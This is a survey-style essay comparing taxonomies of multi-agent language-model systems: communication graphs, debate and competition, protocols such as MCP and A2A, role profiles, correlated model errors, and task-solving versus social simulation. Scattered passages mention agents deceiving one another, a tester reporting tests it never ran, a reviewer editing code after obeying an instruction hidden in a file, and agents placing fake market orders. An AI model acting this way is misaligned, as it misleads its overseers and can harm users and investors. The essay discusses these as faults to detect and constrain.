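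A well-connected group may be unable to finish its task. If every result needs the compliance checker's approval and the checker fails, the other four agents can still exchange messages over the complete graph, but they cannot release a report unless the decision rule provides for a replacement.

The example also shows that the graph reveals little about authority. If E moves from B to C, the tree has A at the top and B and C below it, each with one worker. The links then form the chain D–B–A–C–E, so this three-level hierarchy has the same communication structure as a five-agent production line with no manager.

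### The boundaries of "centralized"

As a graph, a star is a tree with two levels. It is also a hierarchy of authority only if the center can give orders, which a relay or a vote counter cannot do. Luo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both describe centralized systems whose center can give orders, so centralized systems in their schemes are two-level hierarchies.

Zhu and colleagues try to distinguish a centralized pattern, in which one supervisor directs the workers, from a hierarchical pattern, which has a tree of managers. But their hierarchical examples include Magentic-One, in which a lead orchestrator directs specialized agents, and a mode of the CrewAI toolkit in which one manager delegates to a crew. As described, both have only two levels and would also fit the centralized pattern. A clearer rule would reserve "hierarchical" for systems in which at least one agent both receives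 and gives orders.

"Layered" is another distinct category. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with DyLAN, a system that arranges agents like the layers of a neural network and passes their answers forward. Passing an answer to the next layer does not give either layer authority over the other. Tran and colleagues describe a separate ranker in DyLAN that deactivates weak agents during the run, so the authority they describe belongs to the ranker.

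The boundary with "decentralized" is weaker still, because Guo and colleagues allow "a group of central agents". Zou and colleagues similarly allow a group of core agents, and Moore a small set of high-level agents. None of them says how large the group may be. Suppose that *k* of *n* agents form the core, that core agents all have links to each other, and that every other agent has a link to each core agent. The number of links is then

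*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k*(*n* − *k*)

With five agents, a core of one gives 4 links (a star), a core of two gives 7, a core of three gives 9 and a core of four gives 10 (a complete graph). The definition therefore has no point between the star and the complete graph at which a system stops being centralized. A core of two removes the star's main weakness, because the other four agents stay connected if either core agent is lost.

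A system with a core can also have the same graph as a hierarchy. Suppose A and B are the core, C is linked only to A, and D and E are linked only to B. These are the same four links as in the tree above. If A and B are equals, the system is centralized with a group at its center, but if A can overrule B, it is a three-level hierarchy. The graph does not show which is the case.

### Whether coarse labels are enough

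Surveys need not settle every borderline case. Zhu and colleagues call their taxonomy an "analytical lens" that captures a system's dominant structure but omits some runtime detail, and Guo and colleagues present their four structures only as typical ones. In a common design, one orchestrator routes the messages, assigns the work and writes the final answer. All the criteria give this design the same label, so the label alone describes much of how the system is organized.

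Coarse labels can also support practical advice. Zhu and colleagues recommend a single supervisor for roughly three to seven agents and a hierarchy for more than about ten, because one supervisor's context window cannot hold the reports from a large group. Applying this advice requires knowing only how many agents report to the same supervisor.

The labels are less reliable as evidence that a system has a particular advantage. Zhu and colleagues recommend centralized systems where people need to trace every routing decision, as in regulated financial work. But any point that all messages pass through can keep a complete record, even if it is a message pool or a relay with no authority. Halting a worker does require authority, which the hub of a voting star may not have, so a buyer who chose that star because it was "centralized" would get the record but might be unable to halt a worker. Survey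 tables could prevent this confusion by adding a few words to the label, such as "star, majority vote, hub cannot overrule".

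## Cooperation, debate and competition between agents

A communication graph shows which agents can exchange messages, but not whether they work together or against each other. Surveys describe these relationships with a separate set of categories, which Guo and colleagues call *communication paradigms*. *Cooperative* agents work towards a shared goal and exchange information to improve a joint solution. Agents in a *debate* defend their own views and criticize each other's, which Guo and colleagues consider ideal for reaching a consensus or refining a solution. *Competitive* agents pursue their own goals, which may conflict.

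Tran and colleagues sort channels into three *collaboration types*: cooperation, competition and a mixture of the two called *coopetition*. They do not treat debate as a separate type. Their formulas for cooperation and competition use *O* for the collective goal and *o*ᵢ for the objective of agent *i*.

- Cooperation: *O* = *o*₁ ∪ *o*₂ ∪ … ∪ *o*ₙ. The collective goal consists of all the agents' objectives taken together.
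- Competition: *O* = {*o*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ ≠ *o*ⱼ for all *i* ≠ *j*}. The collective goal is a set of objectives, no two of which are the same.

The competition formula requires objectives to differ, but not to conflict. In the Gomoku job, the planner's objective is a plan and the coder's is a working program. The formula makes them competitors, even though the coder needs the plan. Only the survey's text ties competition to conflicting objectives or limited resources. Its examples meet this condition. In tic-tac-toe, one player's win rules out the other's. In a simulation called CompeteAI, two agents run restaurants and compete for the same 50 customers. Objectives conflict in this sense when progress towards one makes the other harder to reach.

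A single label often cannot describe a whole system. Guo and colleagues place the game Werewolf under all three of their paradigms: cooperation, debate and competition. A few players are secretly werewolves who try to eliminate the villagers, while the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. The werewolves cooperate with each other and compete with the villagers, and everyone argues during the discussion. Tran and colleagues propose classifying each channel between agents separately, which records who is on whose side. However, this classification takes the designer's point of view, since a villager does not know which of its channels are competitive.

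### Where debate belongs

Surveys disagree most about debate. Guo and colleagues treat it as a separate class. Tran and colleagues use it as an example of competition, but note that such competition can still serve a collective goal. Yan and colleagues, who call this axis the *communication goal*, divide cooperation into direct cooperation and "cooperation through debate". They list one debating system, Agent4Debate, under competition, but it debates against people, so the label describes the system's relation to an outside opponent. Its own agents may well be on the same side.

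Researchers use "debate" for several different procedures. In Du and colleagues' version, copies of a model read each other's answers and update their own. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses the word in the same way. Its agents answer independently, see all the other answers once, and may then revise their own. The most common answer is selected. This kind of debate barely fits Guo and colleagues' definition, because no agent has to defend its answer or attack another's.

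The committees in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) come closer to an argument. Each member first records a choice and its reasons. A router then sends one member's contribution to another for a reply. Members argue from their own positions, which may be the same. In a debate about university education, for example, two different models both first chose "completely disagree".

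Other systems assign agents to disagree. Arunkumar and colleagues describe designs in which one agent plays devil's advocate to test a proposed solution. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes M-MAD, which pairs agents with opposing stances and has another agent combine the results of their debates. In the debate before a judge, two agents argue opposite sides to persuade the judge.

Criticism is also hard to classify outside debate. Tran and colleagues class the LEGO system as competitive at the stage where a Critic gives an Explainer feedback over several rounds, but they class the self-reflection loop in which an evaluator scores an actor's attempts as cooperative. Both are cooperation by the test of conflicting objectives, because one agent's criticism helps another improve its work and the critic gains nothing if the work stays bad.

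### Conflicting goals and assigned disagreement

Separating conflicting goals from procedures that tell agents to disagree makes these cases easier to classify, because either can occur without the other.

| | No assigned disagreement | Assigned disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | ChatDev's instructor and assistant; Du and colleagues' debate | A devil's advocate who tests the group's answer |
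| Conflicting goals | Two restaurants competing for customers | Two debaters who each have instructions to win over a judge |

The judged debate is in the bottom row because only one side can win, which gives the debaters conflicting objectives even though the developer just wants a correct answer from either side. If the developer instructed the debaters only to present the best case for each side, the debate would move to the top row. The classification therefore depends on the wording of the instructions, which survey tables do not include.

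The distinction between cooperation and competition matters for judging whether agents may deceive one another. Yan and colleagues associate cooperation with transparency and trust, and competition with persuasive or deceptive messages. They classify debate as cooperation, but Tran and colleagues classify judged debate as competition. A reader who relied on these associations would therefore expect honesty from a judged debate under the first scheme and deception under the second.

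A conflict of goals gives an agent a reason to mislead. An agent playing a werewolf will probably lose if it admits its role, and a debater that must persuade a judge does better by leaving out facts that help the other side. A devil's advocate has no such reason, though it may argue for an answer that the same model would reject under a neutral prompt. This misleads nobody if the other agents know its role, but if they do not, they may count its argument as an independent opinion and give it too much weight.

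Labeling a system "competitive" or a "debate" does not specify whether its agents may deceive, so a designer has to state this separately. The rules of Werewolf permit lying, but two restaurants can compete on menus and prices without lying to anyone. In a debate over a medical diagnosis, an agent assigned to oppose the majority may question how the others read a test result, but it should not invent one.

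The committee procedure in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* records each member's view before the debate starts, so a reviewer looking for deception could compare that view with what the member argues later. A difference would not prove deception, since the member may have changed its answer after reading a good reply, but it would show which messages to examine.

### Negotiation and mixture-of-experts models

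Tran and colleagues illustrate coopetition with negotiation, which fits the category well. Suppose one agent buys for a shop and another sells for a factory, and they must agree on a price and a delivery date. Early delivery is worth 8 points to the buyer and a low price is worth 3. A high price is worth 9 points to the seller and late delivery is worth 2. If they reach no deal, both get nothing.

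| Deal | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery, high price | 8 | 9 |
| Late delivery, low price | 3 | 2 |
| Early delivery, low price | 11 | 0 |
| Late delivery, high price | 0 | 11 |

Both agents prefer the first deal to the second, so they have a common interest in finding it, but each would do better still if it won on both points. The buyer and seller want opposite things on both price and delivery. They can cooperate only because they care about the two issues to different degrees, which lets each give way on the one that matters less to it. This example differs slightly from the definition in Tran and colleagues' summary table, which has agents collaborate on some tasks and compete on others.

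Negotiation also gives agents reasons both to be honest and to lie, so neither "cooperative" nor "competitive" describes it. The seller could pretend to care a lot about late delivery and demand a concession for giving it up. But if both sides misstate their priorities, they may miss the deal worth 8 and 9.

Coopetition in this sense mixes cooperation and competition within one channel, while a judged debate mixes them across separate channels. Yan and colleagues use a single "mixed" category for systems that combine the two, so their label does not show which arrangement a system uses.

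Mixture-of-experts models, which Tran and colleagues also count as coopetition, are a much weaker example. Even if the experts were agents, the example would fail because no expert has its own objective that another's success could hinder. Training normally adjusts the experts and the gate that selects among them together, to reduce the error of the whole model. The experts "compete" only in the sense that the gate selects some outputs and not others.

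The survey also classifies such selection inconsistently. It classes MetaQA, which trains several question-answering experts together and picks the best candidate answer, as competition rather than coopetition. In both designs, selection is part of the decision structure. A program can choose the best of five answers whether the agents that wrote them are rivals, partners or unaware of each other.

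### Other meanings of "communication paradigm"

Guo and colleagues use "communication paradigm" for the agents' stance towards one another. Yan and colleagues use the same term for how agents represent and transmit information, listing message passing, speech acts and the blackboard. In message passing, an agent sends text to one or more others. A *speech act* is an utterance that performs an action, such as giving an order or making a promise.

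Message passing and the blackboard are media, and an agent can perform a speech act, such as giving an order, through either one. The categories therefore overlap, and Yan and colleagues' own table lists both message passing and speech acts for ChatDev and for Du and colleagues' debate. The table lists only the blackboard for MetaGPT, although MetaGPT's product manager uses documents to instruct other roles on what to build.

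They describe the rest of an exchange along three more axes:

- *Strategy* is the timing of messages. Agents can speak one by one, all at once, or all at once with a summarizer that condenses what they said. Taking turns is slow in a large group, while speaking at once can leave agents responding to outdated messages.
- *Object* is whom or what the agent communicates with: itself, other agents, the environment or a person.
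- *Content* is explicit when it consists of language, code or structured data, and implicit when agents infer it from behaviour or changes in the environment. In a simulation of diplomacy, for instance, a country's moves can reveal its intentions without any message.

Implicit content is worth recording because an agent can mislead others through its actions even when everything it writes is true. The timing labels are less dependable. Yan and colleagues classify MetaGPT as simultaneous talk with a summarizer, but its five roles work in a fixed sequence and none is a summarizer.

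*Exchange-of-Thought* (2023) uses "communication paradigm" in yet another sense, to mean the shape of the network. In its Memory paradigm, every model receives every other model's output. In Report, the models communicate through a central model, and in Relay, each passes its output to the next around a ring. Debate is a binary tree in which pairs of models exchange answers and a parent model receives both. The paper's formulas count the outputs that all the models receive in a round, including their own from the round before. For three models, the totals are 9 in Memory, 7 in Report, 6 in Relay and 7 in Debate.

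This scheme would classify Du and colleagues' debate, in which each copy reads all the others' answers, as Memory, not Debate. Arunkumar and colleagues instead treat debate as a mesh. Debate does not require either shape, since *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* finds debating systems arranged as chains, stars, trees and several other graphs. It lists M-MAD both as a star, because one agent combines the results, and as a graph with two opposing sides.

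### Communication protocols

A *communication protocol* is a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. A developer who connects all the agents with one script can manage without a public standard, but agents and tools from different developers need one. Yan and colleagues compare three such protocols but do not classify systems by protocol, because few systems had adopted them.

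*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols along five dimensions. The table shows its results for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by Anthropic, and Agent2Agent (A2A), developed by Google. The selection dates from July 2025, so later versions of the protocols may differ.

| Dimension | What it records | MCP | A2A |
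|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | What the agent connects to | Tools, services and data | Other agents |
| Payload | What the two sides exchange | Structured data and files | Text as well as structured data |
| Interaction state | Whether the protocol keeps track of a session | No | Yes |
| Discovery | How the agent finds the other side | It must already know the address | It can look in a central registry |
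| Schema flexibility | Whether message formats can vary | Several formats, fixed in advance | Several formats, fixed in advance |

Suppose an agent that writes financial reports needs exchange rates and a translation. For the rates, it could use MCP to connect to a server at a known address, read which tools the server offers and call one with a currency and a date. For the translation, it could use A2A to find another agent through its "Agent Card", a file that describes what the agent can do, and send it the text as a task. The translation agent could request the dialect before returning the result, and A2A would link these messages to the task.

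None of the surveys' axes separates these two exchanges this precisely. Yan and colleagues' "object" axis distinguishes an agent from its environment, but it does not cover whether a session persists or how the two sides find each other. The counterparty dimension is also limited because it records only what a protocol's designers intended it to connect. A tool behind an MCP server may itself run a language-model agent, and the caller may be unable to tell.

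"Centralized" also has a different meaning in this taxonomy. Sander and colleagues call A2A's discovery centralized because agents can look each other up in a registry, even though they can also publish their cards on their own websites or share them privately. Once agents have found each other, they can communicate directly, so a system with centralized discovery can have a decentralized communication structure, and the registry need not have authority over any agent.

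Two of the nine protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate new message formats while they work. Agora's agents start in ordinary language and can then agree on a written description of a more efficient format. Negotiation makes the protocol more versatile but takes time and computation.

The taxonomy does not record whether agents cooperate or compete, and the same A2A message format could carry an honest offer or a false one. Sander and colleagues considered classifying protocols by which side may start an exchange, but rejected this dimension partly because most of the protocols would have had the same value. They also found that all nine protocols largely lacked privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement. A designer who wants to forbid agents from inventing evidence would therefore have to do so in their prompts or in the software that checks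 their messages.

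## Agent profiles and role specialization

Surveys also describe multi-agent systems by their agents' jobs, such as product manager, engineer or reviewer. Each agent gets its job from a *profile*, which specifies its role, traits, skills and limits. Guo and colleagues sort profiles by their source.

- The designer writes a *pre-defined* profile, like those of MetaGPT's product manager and engineer.
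- A language model writes a *model-generated* profile. Guo and colleagues list Generative Agents here, although its researchers wrote each resident's opening paragraph themselves. AgentVerse is a clearer case, because its recruiter agent describes the experts that each task needs.
- A *data-derived* profile comes from an existing dataset. One simulation of a recommender system builds its users from MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings.

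In the survey's table, 29 of the 31 entries include pre-defined profiles, sometimes combined with profiles from another source, so the categories distinguish few systems. They also say little about what the agents do. For example, the table lists Du and colleagues' debate as having a pre-defined profile, "Agents", though its debaters have no roles.

### Rule-based, role-based and model-based strategies

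Tran and colleagues classify how agents coordinate, regardless of where the agents' profiles come from. In a *rule-based* strategy, fixed rules control how agents interact. One such system copies academic peer review, with rules for how agents criticize and revise each other's answers. Fixed rules make a system predictable and easy to debug, but the system works poorly in situations the rules don't cover.

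In a *role-based* strategy, each agent works on one part of the shared goal, usually the part that matches its expertise. BabyAGI, for example, has separate roles for creating tasks, ranking them and carrying them out. A developer can update one role without rebuilding the others, but poorly specified roles can leave gaps or cause conflicts between agents.

In a *model-based* strategy, agents estimate probabilities about their surroundings and each other. In the game Chameleon, for instance, they infer other players' goals from ambiguous clues. "Model" here means a probabilistic model of the situation, so the agents in a model-based system may all run on the same language model.

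The strategies overlap. Tran and colleagues class MetaGPT as role-based, but it also follows a rule, because its roles work in a fixed sequence. Tran and colleagues claim that MetaGPT's specialized agents can verify each other's results, and that this division of work prevents errors from spreading. Whether roles can catch and contain errors like this depends on what a role consists of.

### Four meanings of "role"

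The word "role" can refer to four different things, and a developer can change each one separately.

| Meaning | What the developer changes | Example for a code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The wording of the prompt | "You are a careful senior reviewer" |
| Workflow step | When the agent runs and what it must produce | A turn after the coder, ending in a verdict that the script acts on |
| Tools and permissions | What the software lets the agent do | It can read the code and run tests, but cannot edit files |
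| Underlying model | Which language model writes the output | A different model from the coder's |

Suppose a developer adds a "reviewer" to the Gomoku team. It runs on the coder's model, sees only what the coder has seen, including the coder's entire history, and has the same permissions, including the right to edit files. The reviewer differs from the coder only in having its own persona and, if the script waits for its verdict, its own step in the workflow.

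*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues formally that such a reviewer need not be a separate agent. When every agent in a workflow uses the same model, each step gives that model an agent's prompt and the visible history. A single program can keep one conversation and supply the same prompt, history and tool results at each step. With the same sampling settings, it produces every possible transcript with the same probability as the multi-agent version. The argument shows that running the reviewer as a separate agent adds nothing beyond its prompt, context and tools, but it does not establish whether the prompt is useful.

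### Whether roles change competence

Recent experiments suggest that a persona changes an answer's style more reliably than its quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four prompting methods on 1,140 questions, using 38 expert roles in six fields. Language models judged the answers without being told which method had produced them. Overall scores differed little, but role prompts made answers seem more expert and structured but less readable and less direct. The role prompts worked best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. The questions were synthetic, and model judges may be biased towards a professional tone.

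*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 percentage points. It tested several remedies, which worked only for the largest and most capable models. This is a reason to keep profiles short for agents that perform tasks, since a personality that makes a simulated resident believable could make a coding agent perform worse.

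Neither experiment tested personas in a team, where one agent's tone may affect another's decision. For example, a reviewer that sounds more expert could persuade the coder to accept bad advice.

Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested roles as workflow steps. They compared a single agent with a team of three on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 system-administration and software tasks with automatic tests. The team had a Solver, a Tester that could send work back, and a Summarizer, all running on the same model. With GPT-5-mini, the team solved 34.1% of the tasks and the single agent 29.6%. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the team solved 9.0% and the single agent 9.7%.

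The gain for GPT-5-mini is weak evidence for specialization, because the team wrote about twice as much text as the single agent and may have benefited from the extra computation. The gain was also smaller when measured by individual tests passed instead of whole tasks solved. The team scored 53.0% and the single agent 51.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between the team's own runs.

### Mixing models

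Changing an agent's underlying model should affect its abilities more than giving it a persona. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed models, seven centralized and six decentralized, on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require combining information from several websites. The table shows the centralized teams that paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, with the score of an all-strong team for comparison.

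| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

On average, the seven centralized mixtures scored 12.6 percentage points below the all-strong teams. The decentralized mixtures, in which three agents debated and voted, scored 2.0 points above the all-strong teams. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the stronger model in each mixture. In all three families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, but the differences were only two to five points, which could easily be due to chance on a benchmark of 100 questions.

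The Anthropic results are also uncertain because the paper gives two baselines for the all-strong centralized team, 43% in a table and 32% in a figure. With the lower baseline, both Anthropic mixtures would beat the all-strong team, but the average for all seven centralized mixtures would still be about 9 points below baseline.

Most of these teams replaced a strong model with a weaker one from the same family, so their losses are unsurprising. Only one team combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers. It scored 17%, 20 points below its baseline, but one team is too few to tell whether combining equally able models from different companies helps. Any benefit depends largely on whether the models make different mistakes.

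### How far errors coincide

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using results for 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models shared more errors, so replacing weak agents with better ones may make their mistakes more alike.

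Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones, and this comparison does not separate that effect from shared errors.

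*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A standard formula shows what this means for averaging. If *n* forecasts have the same error variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

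*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only about 15%. If the errors were independent, the variance would fall by two thirds.

Forecasts probably overstate how much the models share misconceptions. If two models both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they make the same error even if 70% was a reasonable estimate. The legal questions avoid this problem because they have fixed answers.

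### Whether a role provides an independent check

The case for specialized roles as a safeguard has four premises:

1. The reviewer has a different role from the coder.
2. The different role makes it examine the work differently.
3. It is therefore no more likely to miss a fault because the coder made it.
4. When it finds a fault, it can stop the work or send it back.

If all four hold, the reviewer catches most of the coder's faults. Suppose the coder makes a serious fault in 20% of programs and the reviewer misses 20% of faults. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the coder's faults, 4% of programs reach the user with a serious fault. If the reviewer misses 80% of the faults that this coder makes, 16% of programs reach the user with a serious fault.

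The third premise, independence, fails when all the agents share a model, because the coder and the reviewer then have the same gaps in knowledge. If the coder leaves diagonal wins out of Gomoku because the model has the rules wrong, the reviewer will probably miss the error. Using a different model for the reviewer reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since different models often give the same wrong answers. The experiments on personas also weaken the second premise, because a new job title may change the tone of a review more than its content.

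Two agents that share a model can still make different errors. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among copies of one model beat a single copy, so the copies must have made some different mistakes. In addition, the studies of correlated errors tested models on answering questions, whereas a reviewer judges an existing answer. A model may recognize a fault in finished code even if it would have made the same mistake when writing the code.

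A reviewer that uses the same model as the coder can still have a different context and different tools, which is the best reply to the argument from shared models. A reviewer that receives only the user's request and the finished code does not see the coder's reasoning, so it may notice that the coder misread the request. One that runs the program also gets evidence from outside the model. If a diagonal line of five stones does not end the game, the test fails even if the model judged the code correct. But someone must think to test a diagonal line, so tests written by the user or taken from a published rulebook are a stronger check than tests that the same model invents.

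This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In Sander and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, the Tester received the Solver's summary rather than its full reasoning, and GPT-5-mini's score rose. The experiment did not vary context alone, so the gain may have come from more attempts rather than a fresh view. The team solved only about a third of the tasks, yet the Tester sent nothing back in 72% of GPT-5-mini's trials, so it probably approved many failed solutions. In a five-agent version, a final Approver could return work to the Solver or the Tester, but did so in only 19 of 257 trials.

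Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept the earlier agents' view of the task, and they recommend telling reviewers to challenge that view. They did not test this advice. Such instructions might make a reviewer look harder for faults, but they cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### What a profile tells a safety reviewer

Where a safety assessor can find the agents' instructions depends on the source of their profiles. Pre-defined profiles are available before the system runs. Model-generated profiles can change from task to task, so the assessor needs logs of them and the prompt that produced them. With data-derived profiles, the assessor should also ask whose data the developer used and who is missing from it. Guo and colleagues describe some agents that change their own profiles or goals as they work, so even a complete set of starting profiles may become outdated.

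The category does not identify the model behind each role, what each agent can see, or, most importantly, which limits the software enforces. Guo and colleagues include constraints in their description of a profile. Sander and colleagues say that profiles define tool access, but they create their own system's profiles entirely through prompts.

A prompt can tell the code reviewer not to edit files, but it doesn't prevent edits. If the reviewer's account has write access, it can still change the code because it misunderstood its task or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file. If the account is read-only, the edit fails whatever the model writes. A reviewer with write access and one without can have identical profiles, so the assessor has to inspect their accounts and tools. Enforced limits matter most when an agent leaves its role, and records of who set them help establish who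 is responsible for the agent's actions. A simple test is to have the reviewer try to edit a file and check that the edit fails.

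## Systems that solve tasks and systems that simulate societies

Most of the systems described so far are built to complete a task, such as writing a working game or answering a question. Generative Agents, the simulated town, has no such task. Guo and colleagues mainly divide applications by this difference in their survey. In *problem solving*, agents combine specialized skills to complete a task. In *world simulation*, they play people, firms or countries, and researchers study what happens.

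Problem solving covers software development, teams of robots, science experiments and "science debate", in which agents answer a mathematical, factual or medical question by debating it. World simulation covers societies, games, psychology, economies, recommender systems, policy making and the spread of disease. One large simulation project used 8,563 agents to model a social network discussing gender discrimination and 17,945 to model one discussing nuclear energy.

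### The blanks in the summary table

The survey's summary table has columns for each entry's communication paradigm and structure. All 11 problem-solving entries have values in both columns, and their structures include layered, centralized, decentralized and a shared message pool. Of the 20 simulation entries, seven have neither value, including Generative Agents and the other four under "Society". The remaining 13 are all labeled "decentralized", although the survey's text says that simulations use diverse methods of communication. The structure column therefore helps readers tell problem-solving systems apart, but it doesn't help with simulations.

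A blank means that the original paper does not specifically mention a paradigm or structure, so a label might still fit. The blank is clearly right for one entry, Agent4Rec, which has no communication structure because its 1,000 simulated film viewers never communicate with each other. But the table lists interaction between agents as a source of feedback for all five society entries. Generative Agents could have counted as decentralized under the survey's own definition, because its residents talk to each other directly.

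That label would fill the gap but add little. The developer of a task-solving system decides who can message whom in order to get the work done. In a simulation, who talks to whom is often one of the results, so a label chosen before the run cannot describe it. Park and colleagues tracked how relationships in their simulated town changed, and other researchers have tested whether a few agents attract most of the links, as happens on social media.

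The structural labels therefore suit task-solving systems much better than simulations, but structure can still affect a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network with fixed links. They varied how strongly the links favoured like-minded agents and which agents had the most links, and both changes shifted their measures of polarization. "Decentralized" could describe every version, so a survey of simulations would need finer labels.

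### Correct results and faithful behaviour

The two kinds of system differ most clearly in what counts as success. A task-solving system succeeds if its result is correct, and a simulation succeeds if it is faithful to the people or process it represents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, judge faithfulness by *operational validity*, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose and conditions of use. For example, an epidemic simulation needs realistic decisions about staying at home, but its residents' small talk doesn't have to be realistic.

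Under this definition, the same behaviour can be a success in one system and an error in the other.

| What an agent does | In a system that solves a task | In a simulation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question that most people get wrong | Success | Error, if the agent represents an ordinary person |
| Adopts the majority's wrong answer | Error | Accurate, if people do so about as often |
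| Hides a fact from another agent | Usually an error | Accurate, if the person would have hidden it |
| Logs an action it did not take | Error | Error, because it corrupts the data |

The first row describes a known problem. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Aher and colleagues ran classic experiments on simulated participants. Larger models reproduced human behaviour more faithfully overall, but they were unrealistically accurate on questions that tested knowledge.

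Deception is likewise a fault in a system that solves tasks but can be necessary in a simulation. If the tester in the Gomoku job reports tests that it never ran, the team may release a broken game. But if real used-car sellers often keep quiet about faulty gearboxes, a simulated seller that always disclosed them would make the market look more honest than the real one. Social Simulacra, which fills a planned online community with 1,000 invented members, generates antisocial behaviour as well as ordinary posts, and a designer needs both to find out whether the community's rules will hold.

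Lies in a simulation are realistic only if the right characters tell them about as often as people would. A simulated market is unrealistic if every seller lies or if none does. Lying is also acceptable only between characters, because researchers need a true record of what each character did. A safety reviewer who counts deceptive messages therefore has to know the system's purpose before treating them as faults.

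The division applies to how software is used, since the same software can both solve tasks and simulate societies. Larooij and Törnberg exclude MetaGPT from their review of simulations because it was not designed to model human behaviour. They include AgentVerse because its agents showed conformity and destructive behaviour in Minecraft. Developers can also use AgentVerse to write programs.

### Werewolf, trading and a simulated public

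Guo and colleagues list Werewolf as a simulation. Their entry covers two projects: in one, agents reflect on past conversations, and in the other, they are trained through trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Both projects aim to improve play, so by the test of success they are solving a task. Werewolf would be a simulation if the researchers wanted to know how people play. An agent that won with a strategy no person would think of would succeed at the task but fail as a simulation. A werewolf's claim to be a villager suits both uses, because it helps the agent win and is what a human player would say.

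Games have a third use, testing agents, which the division does not cover. AvalonBench tests language-model agents on Avalon, another game of hidden roles. Such a test succeeds if it measures the agents' abilities correctly, even if the agents lose and play nothing like people.

TradingGPT, a system of agents that debate trades, is also hard to place. The survey classifies it as economic simulation but lists its goal as improving financial trading. It is the only simulation entry in the table whose environment is labeled "physical", the survey's term for the real world. A simulation of traders would have to reproduce their bad decisions too, but a system meant to trade profitably is solving a task, whether it uses historical prices or a live market.

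The survey describes TradingGPT's memory, debates and trader personalities but does not mention live orders, so the word "physical" is weak evidence that it traded real money. If a system does trade real money, its connection to the market matters more than its category, because agents that place fake orders to move a price may defraud real investors. In a sandbox, the same orders would not lose anyone outside it any money.

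A simulated public used to choose a policy belongs to both categories. Guo and colleagues describe a simulated island town facing a water-pollution crisis, and they suggest that such models could help policymakers anticipate the effects of their decisions. Suppose a city wants to choose the quarantine rule that more people will obey. In reality, 60% of residents would obey rule A and 50% would obey rule B.

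| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule the city would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 60% | 50% | A |
| Simulation X | 90% | 80% | A |
| Simulation Y | 54% | 56% | B |

Simulation Y is much closer to the truth on both rules but leads the city to the wrong choice, while Simulation X is 30 points too high on both and still leads to the right one. X's error would matter if the city also wanted to estimate how many hospital beds it needs. Operational validity therefore depends on purpose, and no single score can show that a simulation is valid for every use.

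The city's system as a whole solves a task, but its agents need different standards. Simulated residents who promise to stay at home and then go out may be accurate portrayals of real people, but an agent that summarizes the results for the city council has to report them honestly.

### How researchers validate simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulations with interacting language-model agents, which they found through a database search in March 2025 and the reference lists of the papers from that search. They recorded how each paper checked its simulation against human behaviour. The counts below add up to more than 35 because some papers had more than one main method.

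| Main method | Papers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or a language model | 12 | Believable behaviour may be inaccurate |
| Resemblance to known social patterns | 14 | The model may have read about the pattern in training |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | The data may not bear on the simulation's purpose |
| Comparison with earlier models | 2 | The earlier models may be wrong |
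| Internal consistency | 1 | A stable simulation may still be unrealistic |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective checks. Generative Agents, for instance, had crowd workers rate how believable the residents' interview answers were. Most papers also reported only one run, although a language model can respond differently each time. One person did all the coding for the review, so some classifications may be debatable, but changing a few of them is unlikely to alter the overall pattern.

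Comparison with human data is the strongest of these methods, but researchers often compare the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulations meant to test how a social media platform's algorithm affects its users. Several papers compared the style of simulated posts with that of real ones, when they needed to compare how users react to and share posts.

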